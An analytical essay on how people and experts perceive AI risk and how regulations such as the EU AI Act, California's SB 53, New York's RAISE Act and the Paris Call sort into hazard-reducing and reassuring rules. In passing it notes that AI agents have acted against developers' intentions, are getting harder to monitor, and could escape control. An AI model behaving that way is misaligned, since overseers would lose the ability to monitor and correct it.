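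Respondents' opinions also varied with how well they knew ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among respondents familiar with research on supervising AI systems more capable than humans, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

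Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the data also fit other explanations. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the word "overstated" was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers or work on them, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. In a more direct test, Field gave participants one of four short readings, three of which warned about dangers from technology, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading doesn't teach people much, but this result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

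These surveys show that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they don't measure it the way crash records measure the danger of a car. A regulator can check an expert's reasons, and perhaps her record on other questions, but not whether an estimate of 3% is closer to the truth than one of 0.38%.

### Acting before there is data

A regulator could act only on measured risks, which would be reasonable for driverless cars. If Waymo's cars had turned out to be worse than human drivers, a few hundred crashes would have shown it, and California could have taken them off the road. The main objection is that some harms can happen only once. A regulator who waits for data on the loss of human control over AI might get it too late to use it. In practice, a rule that ignores unmeasured risks treats them as zero, as British hygienists did when they left cancer out of their estimate for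 asbestos. One of Field's respondents thought the biggest risk was "that people rule out [catastrophic risk] as impossible".

Another respondent complained that the assigned reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". This complaint suggests a serious reply to the objection. Without a demand for evidence, people can assert risks without limit. Suppose someone claims that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The claim implies an expected loss of 8,000 lives, enough to justify a very expensive rule. Someone else can claim that delaying the same model has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving humanity defenceless against a plague. The two claims support opposite policies, and if neither needs evidence, the regulator has no reason to prefer one to the other.

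The reply is a good reason to reject bare assertions, but not every claim about an unmeasured risk is a bare assertion. Those who warn about losing control of AI can set out the steps that would lead to it, and researchers can test some of them. AI agents have already acted in ways their developers did not intend, and there is evidence that monitoring them is getting harder. There is much less evidence on whether an AI agent would try to take control, or could succeed. Breaking the claim into steps shows which parts have support and what evidence would weaken the rest, though it doesn't produce a trustworthy probability.

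Rules can also produce the missing data. In 2021, when driverless taxis were still rare, the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report their crashes. The agency could justify the order without knowing how dangerous the cars were. Without those reports, outsiders would have had little means of checking Waymo's 82% figure.

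## What the public fears about AI and how experts differ

Public fear of AI is much easier to measure than the danger itself, and American pollsters measured it repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 38% were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents harming it (33%). Most (86%) wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

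A week later, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research reported that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about eight in ten adults also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Quinnipiac University Poll had earlier found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm.

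### What the questions leave out

The 73% who are concerned about human survival may include both people who worry about it often and people who had never thought about it before the survey. As in many surveys about crime, the question measured how concerned people were, not how often they worried. The phrase "could potentially threaten" is also easy to agree with. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 1,000 may reasonably be concerned, since that implies an expected loss of eight million lives.

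Headlines often make the fear sound stronger than the polls show. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which most people believed that AI could destroy humanity, which a person can believe without being terrified. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a figure ten points lower than Quinnipiac's two weeks later. Fear may have grown in between, but Quinnipiac's figure also measured concern about a potential threat, which is milder than fear of the end of humanity.

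The question about misuse and autonomous agents has a different weakness. It recorded only which danger worried each person more, so it doesn't support a Quinnipiac computer scientist's conclusion that Americans are "much more worried" about people misusing AI. If everyone rated their worry about misuse at eight out of ten and their worry about agents at seven, the result would be 100% to 0%, although the two fears were almost equal.

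AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI without mentioning any harm. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up the killer robots in *Terminator*. A regulator who knew only that Theusch thought AI was moving too fast could not tell whether to retrain truck drivers or test models for dangerous capabilities.

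Opinions about AI can also change in an evening. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him on stage. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies were largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

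These people had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and some may have felt that they ought to sound more worried afterwards. Most (54 of 89) did not change their answers. National opinion seems steadier, since the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September. Still, many people seem ready to change their estimates of catastrophic risk, which makes those estimates a poor basis for a rule that has to last for years.

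### Forty-eight systems and three tiers

Most polls ask about "AI" as a whole, but legislators have to decide which uses to restrict. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk, sets mandatory requirements for "high-risk" systems, and leaves "minimal-risk" ones mostly to voluntary codes. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the public would sort AI systems into the same tiers.

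Researchers analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each participant rated four systems drawn at random from a list of 48. Twelve systems on the list were minimal-risk, such as one that summarises books; 26 were high-risk, such as one that grades exams; and ten were banned, such as one that predicts from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime. On a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme), participants scored the risk each system posed to 13 rights and values, including personal data, a fair trial and democracy. They then said whether each system should be banned, regulated in some way or not regulated.

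Participants saw moderate risk almost everywhere. The average score was highest for personal data (3.76) and lowest for the environment (2.57). Lima and colleagues think that people who agreed with the Act would have given banned systems about 6 and minimal-risk systems between 0 and 2. The largest gap between those two tiers on any of the 13 scales was 0.67 points, for liberty. For each of the 48 systems, most participants wanted regulation without a ban. Even for the banned systems that people most wanted to prohibit, only about one in four chose a ban. Participants also thought the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and record-keeping, were about equally important in every tier. Answers were similar across the four countries.

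### Can people tell AI systems apart?

Lima and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may be unable to judge how dangerous different AI systems are, or they may want minimum standards for all AI and so reject tiers that exempt some systems. A regulator would give the ratings little weight under the first explanation but might rewrite the law under the second.

Participants rated banned systems as significantly riskier than minimal-risk ones on 12 of the 13 scales, all except intellectual property. The gaps were small, but careless answers can't explain why. The researchers had removed people who failed attention checks, and 83% of participants would have had to answer at random to shrink a true gap of four points to 0.67.

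The design may have hidden some of the differences. Each participant saw four systems drawn at random from 48, so only about 39% would have seen both a banned system and a minimal-risk one. Someone who sees only a book summariser and three exam graders may call the summariser moderately risky because nothing else on the list is much worse. Lima and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have struggled to tell 13 abstract rights apart.

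A German survey with a simpler question found much larger differences between uses of AI. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the public to rate short statements about what AI might do within ten years. *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. On a scale from −100 to +100, people rated the risk to themselves at −6 for AI that keeps elderly people company, 18 for AI that determines their leisure activities, 58 for AI that decides on hiring and firing, and 65 for AI that administers justice. Those ratings span just over a third of the scale, while the tiers in Lima's study differed by at most a ninth. Ratings of single uses vary more than averages over a whole tier, but the spread still shows that people can tell AI systems apart.

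The evidence that people reject the tiers is also weak, because "regulated in some way" covers everything from a warning label to a licence. Someone who wants a label on the book summariser and strict tests for the exam grader would tick the same box for both, even though she agrees with the Act that riskier systems need stricter rules and disagrees only with exempting the summariser. Lima and colleagues note that EU data protection law already works roughly this way, with some duties for everyone and more where the risk is greater.

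There is some support for extending basic duties to all AI. In the European Commission's 2020 public consultation, 39% of citizens agreed that only high-risk systems should face mandatory requirements, compared with 55% of businesses. But only 406 citizens responded, and they had chosen to take part. Respondents to the consultation and to Lima's survey were not told what the extra rules would cost. The low support for bans is also uncertain. The Act bans some practices because of the harm they do, and the researchers could not describe that harm without nudging people towards a ban.

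### Experts and the public on 71 scenarios

Brauner and colleagues also put their statements to 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. Each participant rated 15 of the 71 statements. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky (19 against the public's 35) and more useful than the public did. In judging whether a development would be good overall, the experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks, while the public gave them about twice as much.

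| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
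| decides on medical treatments | 47 | 30 | 13 | 46 |
| drives cars independently | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 |

Only about 25 experts rated each statement. If their ratings of a single statement varied as much as their ratings overall, a gap of less than about 26 points between experts and the public could easily be due to chance. Three or four of the 71 statements would show a larger gap by chance alone.

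Some of the public's risk ratings are also hard to take literally. The public gave "creates many jobs" a risk of 29, while the experts gave it −21. It isn't obvious what danger people saw in more jobs. They may have been expressing a general feeling about AI, as theories of affect predict. People who saw high risks also tended to see low benefits, and this correlation was about twice as strong among the public (−0.64) as among the experts (−0.30).

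### Dread, novelty and general worry

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control. That would place it high on the psychometric paradigm's "unknown" factor and give it at least one of the main features of dread. For other hazards, dread has predicted fear much better than novelty has, so the lack of control probably matters more. Theusch told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI, and the German public rated AI escaping human control as one of the riskier scenarios. But a single position for AI on these scales would hide large differences between scenarios. The Germans' risk ratings ranged from −22 for AI with a sense of humour to 68 for AI used by criminals.

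Some of the fear may have little to do with AI. Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 Americans from a Pew Research Center survey into four groups by their answers about AI. The most worried group, which they call "Extreme Alarm", made up 29%. Groups that were more concerned about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers in their area as more serious. Rafe and colleagues see this as evidence that worldview shapes both fears. A simpler explanation could be that some people choose strong answers to every question. In either case, an AI law would probably do little to reduce that part of the fear.

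### Trust and the demand for rules

Public support for restricting AI varies with trust as well as perceived risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more or saw greater risks were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some systems. Those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to support restrictions.

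An earlier survey of 2,000 Americans, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that trust in the organisations developing and managing AI did not predict support for developing it. The two results are compatible because a person can trust the government to regulate AI without caring much whether anyone develops it.

Recent polls fit the pattern for companies. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and demand for safety standards was overwhelming. Trust in government fits less well. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few people thought either party was better at it, yet most still wanted the government to keep AI under control. Distrust of the companies may outweigh distrust of politicians. These are correlations, but if trust in companies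 reduces demand for rules, a reassurance rule that raised that trust could make hazard rules harder to pass.

People expect laws to reassure them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people in the United Kingdom, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. They were predicting how they would feel about laws that didn't yet exist, and they may have been wrong. Respondents also wanted a hazard rule, with 88% saying it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that risked serious harm.

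### Where the fears match

The public and the experts agree most about what people and institutions might do with AI. Both groups in the German study gave high risk ratings to criminal misuse, surveillance of private life, AI in warfare and AI that hires and fires. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found in 2024 that American experts and the American public were both sceptical about AI's role in news and elections.

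Public fear exceeds expert concern mainly where machines act without a person in charge. The gap in perceived risk was 47 points for driverless cars, 50 for planes that fly themselves and 33 for AI that decides on medical treatments. Crash records can test the fear of driverless cars, and Waymo's low injury rate on city streets suggests that the experts were closer to the truth. No such records exist for AI that escapes human control or destroys humanity. The public thought both outcomes much more likely than the experts did, but the gaps in perceived risk were small enough to be due to chance. Even the public rated the destruction of humanity within ten years on the unlikely side of the scale. The experts answered by late 2024, before much of the recent evidence that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Other surveys show that experts disagree deeply about catastrophe.

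Discrimination is the clearest case in which the public worries less than experts do. The experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups. They also rated the risk 24 points higher, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Victims may never learn that an algorithm was involved, so people have little experience from which to judge how common such discrimination is.

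Jobs don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Experts and the public saw similar risk in AI destroying many jobs, but the experts regarded it as slightly good overall and the public as clearly bad. McClain and colleagues found a similar split in the United States, where 73% of experts but 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The German experts were also less worried about their own careers. Knowing about neural networks may help a researcher predict which jobs will disappear, but it gives her no special authority on whether the gains to others make up for a truck driver's lost income.

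Brauner and colleagues chose experts for their work on AI, not on crime, employment or war, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge even of AI. A fraud investigator may know more about criminal misuse than most of the 119. Ordinary people also have experience that researchers may lack. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 58% said they had encountered financial fraud involving AI at least a few times, and 57% of Black people were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the general population. Someone the police stop because of a false match knows more about the harm it does than an engineer who measures how often false matches happen.

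## Which AI rules reassure people and which reduce hazards

Legislators usually promise that an AI law will make people both safer and more confident. But one law can contain a provision that prevents accidents and another that mostly reassures people, so the two questions for sorting rules work better on single provisions than on whole laws. The first is whether the provision would be worth keeping if it reassured nobody, and the second is whether it would be worth keeping if it prevented no harm.

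### How the AI Act sorts systems

The EU's AI Act aims both to reassure people and to reduce hazards. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, its purpose is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission's *AI Act* page says the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer".

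Its duties depend on which tier a system falls into:

1. **Banned:** the system does something on a list of prohibited practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police.
2. **High-risk:** the system is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a surgical robot, or its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as grading exams or sorting job applications. A developer can escape the second route by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.
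3. **Transparency duties:** the system talks to people or generates content, so they must be able to find out that it is AI.
4. **Minimal risk:** everything else, with almost no duties.

In these steps, a system's tier depends on its purpose, not on how often it has hurt anyone. Legislators judged which purposes were dangerous. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if they are at least as risky as those already on it. It must consider whether a use has caused harm or "given rise to significant concerns" about harm. Documented complaints therefore count as evidence of danger, though a poll showing general unease probably would not.

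The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. These rules target hazards, so an exam-grading system that meets them should wrongly fail fewer students, even if no student has heard of the Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Those students will have to wait for the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them through a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It wanted the new dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, with a final deadline. European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that members approved an amended version with fixed dates instead, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Cuatrecasas'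 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 24 July 2026 as the date of publication, and the changes took effect three days later.

| Rule | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and exams | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
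| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, says the amendments did not roll back anything already in force.

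The official reason for the delay was that the standards were missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Some delay is defensible, because a developer told to make a system "appropriately" accurate has good reason to ask what that means. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time.

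The Commission already tells Europeans that they can trust AI because of the Act, before the Act's high-risk duties protect them. If an AI system rejects a jobseeker's application in early 2027, those duties will help the jobseeker only as far as developers have already prepared for them.

### Duties for the largest models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and so have no single purpose to place in a tier. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

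These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and its safety chapter covers AI help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI. European Parliament researchers point out that only an official standard would give developers a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard for these models.

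Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for danger. A model trained on twice as much text may be no better at helping a terrorist, and a more efficient developer may build a more dangerous model below the threshold. The Commission can partly solve the second problem by designating models below the threshold. The duties clearly pass the first sorting question, because a developer who finds and fixes a way to extract weapons advice has reduced a hazard whether or not the public notices. Nobody has yet shown how much the duties reduce that hazard. Several large developers were already testing their models before the law required it, so not all of their current tests are effects of the Act.

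### Trustworthy, or acceptable to experts?

The best-known criticism of the Act's language is that it promises trust but treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) make this criticism in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, which examines the Commission's 2021 proposal and its likely effect on trust in AI that public bodies use. They argue that the proposal leaves developers and other technical experts to decide which risks are acceptable.

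Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. The Commission wanted people to trust AI so that they would use it. Its 2020 White Paper called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI".
2. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement. A developer can measure how often a benefits system wrongly rejects people, but that doesn't show how many wrongful rejections are tolerable.
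3. Citizens may disagree with the experts' judgement, or distrust the people who made it. In that case a system can satisfy the law and still not be trusted.
4. People can also trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and calling it trustworthy by law makes the two cases harder to tell apart.

The fourth step matters most for sorting rules. Laux and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment on care plans for people who need nursing. Respondents were more likely to trust a plan prepared with AI over one prepared without it if they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. That assurance could raise trust even if the human had little influence on the result. An official who had to approve 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, for example, would have 72 seconds for each and would probably accept whatever the computer recommended. Her presence might reassure applicants,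 but she would prevent few mistakes.

They also worry that strict auditors may lose customers, because developers who need outside approval for a high-risk system can choose the auditor and pay its fee. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, developers check their own systems.

The critique has its own weaknesses, because it concerns a draft of the Act and the evidence on what creates trust is thin. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) reports a review of 71 articles. Only nine of the empirical articles met all the review's criteria, and none of those nine studied people in the EU. This makes it hard to say whether the Act will build trust.

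*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024) provides the material for the Act's best defence. Nobody has time to investigate every product they use, and a patient can't inspect the software that reads her scan. She needs what Ho and Caals call "proxies of trustworthiness", signs that somebody competent has checked it. The Act's risk tiers and conformity checks divide this work among developers, users and regulators. On this view, experts must decide most questions of acceptability because otherwise everyone would decide alone and badly informed.

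The strength of this defence depends on the quality of the checks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe. If developers' own checks catch half of them, 950 systems reach the market with an official mark, and 50 of those are unsafe. If independent checks catch 90%, 910 systems get the mark, and 10 are unsafe. Buyers see the same mark in both cases and may be equally reassured, although the second scheme lets through a fifth as many unsafe systems.

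Laux and colleagues are therefore right about the word "trustworthy", but their argument is weaker against the duties behind it. If the EU deleted the word from the Act, a requirement to test for bias would prevent as much discrimination as before. The final Act still requires developers to judge the remaining risk "acceptable". Fraser and Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, argued that the draft's demand to reduce such risks as far as possible was unworkable, and preferred a test of what is reasonable. A reasonableness test would at least make the value judgement visible, so people outside the company could dispute it.

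### Labels on AI-generated content

Under the AI Act, developers must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them, and since August 2026 anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The obvious hazard is deception, which a label reduces only if people who see it believe fewer false claims.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines, some of them labelled as AI-generated. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false". If four in five labelled headlines are true, a label that reduces belief in all of them equally will affect more true headlines than false ones.

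Labels also seem to do little against persuasion. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments shifted their views by almost ten points on a 100-point scale. Telling participants that an AI had written the text made no significant difference, although nearly all believed the label. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake video of someone appearing to confess to a crime. Many viewers relied on the video when judging guilt, even after a warning that this specific video was fake.

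These experiments were short, and people may learn to use labels better. Invisible marks may be more useful than visible ones, because platforms can use them to find and remove fakes at scale. But a scammer who clones a grandson's voice will not label the call, and may use software that leaves no mark. If people come to expect labels on fakes, they may trust his call more because it has none.

For now, visible labels mostly reassure people. They still have value, since many people want to know whether a person wrote what they are reading, even if knowing wouldn't change what they believe. The Omnibus's ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images, by contrast, reduces a hazard. Taking the software off the market makes these images harder to produce, while labeling them "AI-generated" would do little for the women they depict.

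### Companion chatbots

American states regulated companion chatbots after families blamed chatbots for the deaths of teenagers. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI, and a 16-year-old boy in California killed himself in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Both families sued. According to the California lawsuit, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm. Such cases show how things can go wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens.

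New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both bind companies that offer chatbots for companionship, and both contain two main duties:

- **A crisis protocol:** the company must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including by referring the user to a crisis service.
- **Reminders:** the chatbot must tell users that it is not human, and repeat this every three hours in a long conversation. In California the repeated reminder is for users the company knows to be minors, and it must also suggest a break.

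The crisis protocol is a hazard rule because it addresses the failure alleged in the California case, that software detected distress and nobody acted on it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week, so even a small improvement in how chatbots respond could help many people. It is harder to know whether referrals work, because people given a hotline number may not call it.

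The reminders look more like reassurance for parents. Most users already know they are talking to software, and a teenager who chats for two hours every night would never see the three-hour reminder. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in 2026 that reminders could harm isolated users, some of whom confide in a chatbot because it isn't human. They called for research on when reminders help, but legislators had already required them.

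From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Like recorded crime, that number could rise because detection improves, so the state will need other evidence to judge whether the law works.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two other state laws deal with catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

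Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing such risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. All developers the law covers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer writes its own safety plan, and a vague plan is easy to follow. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law still makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon a safety promise when a competitor gets ahead, because breaking a published plan is now illegal. The incident reports may be more valuable, since they tell the state about near misses that it could not learn about from newspapers. California is due to publish its first anonymised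 summary of these reports in 2027, so there is little public evidence of the law's effect so far.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

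Both laws target hazards, though they work mostly by producing information. They would be worth very little if they prevented no harm, because few people will ever read a developer's safety plan, let alone be reassured by it.

### Could Washington override them?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can override such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt to do so since then. Congress, however, can override state law by passing a valid statute.

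*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that two members of the House, one from each party, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years in June 2026. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the freeze would apply to state laws on AI development, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Labour unions and consumer groups objected to losing state protections, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

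A later Senate draft went further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026.

Federal pre-emption could therefore weaken or strengthen hazard rules. Pre-empting SB 53 without replacing it would remove the incident reports. A federal regulator that could stop a dangerous release would give Americans a protection that California never enacted and New York dropped, provided it had enough expertise to recognise a dangerous model and enough independence to act.

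### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of a declaration on AI on 9 November 2026, and the Élysée published it that evening in *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

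Some of its commitments would reduce hazards if the signatories kept them. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. Everyone involved promises to work on common methods for evaluating advanced models and to share warnings about serious incidents. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers.

But the Paris Call is voluntary and contains no deadlines or common limit on acceptable risk. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices", so a company could sign without changing anything. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. As written, it offers more reassurance than protection, although it could become the basis for a hazard rule if governments agree on tests and on what happens to a model that fails them.

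Far more countries signed a separate declaration in Paris that week on protecting children from AI. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens signed. Child protection may be less divisive, so the difference doesn't show that governments care little about catastrophic risks.

### Sorting the provisions

| Provision | Harm it could reduce | Reassurance it offers |
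|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Unfair rejections, wrong grades, unsafe products | An official sign that somebody has checked the system |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Weapons made with AI help, loss of control | Knowledge that a regulator oversees the largest models |
| EU ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images | Sexual humiliation and abuse | Confidence that some uses are off limits |
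| Labels on AI-generated content | Deception, though visible labels have done poorly in experiments | A feeling that one can tell what is real |
| Crisis protocols for companion chatbots | Suicide and self-harm | Comfort for parents |
| Reminders that a chatbot is not human | Unhealthy attachment, with little evidence so far | Comfort for parents |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Catastrophes, through safety plans and incident reports | Little, since few people know of them |
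| Paris Call | Catastrophes, if signatories agree on tests and limits | A public show of cooperation |

Most of these provisions could both reassure people and reduce hazards to some degree. When they do, it matters whether the reassurance depends on the protection. An independent test that can keep a dangerous model off the market reassures people because the model might fail it. Laux and colleagues suggest that citizens may see a developer's willingness to face outside review as a sign of trustworthiness. An official who approves 400 decisions a day reassures people equally well whether or not she catches any errors, so her employer has little reason to give her more time for each one.

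Participants in the survey by Lima and colleagues valued the Act's requirements about equally in every tier, so people may not be able to tell which rules reduce hazards and which only reassure. A legislator who wanted only to calm voters could probably do so with the cheapest requirement.

### Is trust a legitimate aim?

The Commission argues for building trust in AI because distrust can also harm people. Suppose doctors who use an AI system to read scans save ten more lives per 10,000 patients than doctors who don't, but 4,000 of those patients refuse to let anyone use it. Four more people die as a result. A rule that persuaded half of those who refused to accept the system would save two of them, even if it didn't improve the system. This benefit, like that of the soldiers in American airports, comes from reassurance.

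The argument is sound, but it depends on the system really being better. If the system caused ten deaths per 10,000 patients instead of preventing ten, the same rule would lead to two deaths. A regulator can't tell which is the case without measuring the system's performance, so she needs evidence about hazards to justify this kind of reassurance rule.

It is also unclear how much distrust keeps people from using AI that would be useful. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, when polls showed widespread distrust of AI. Resistance may be stronger where the stakes are high or people have no choice. In one American experiment that Laux and colleagues review, participants accepted that an algorithmic judge might be quicker and cheaper, but they trusted it less than a human judge and were less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm would judge it. In another, people gave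 more weight to an algorithm's forecasts than to a human expert's. The White Paper's claim that distrust is a main obstacle to the use of AI may be true of courtrooms and hospitals, but it does not describe AI in general well.

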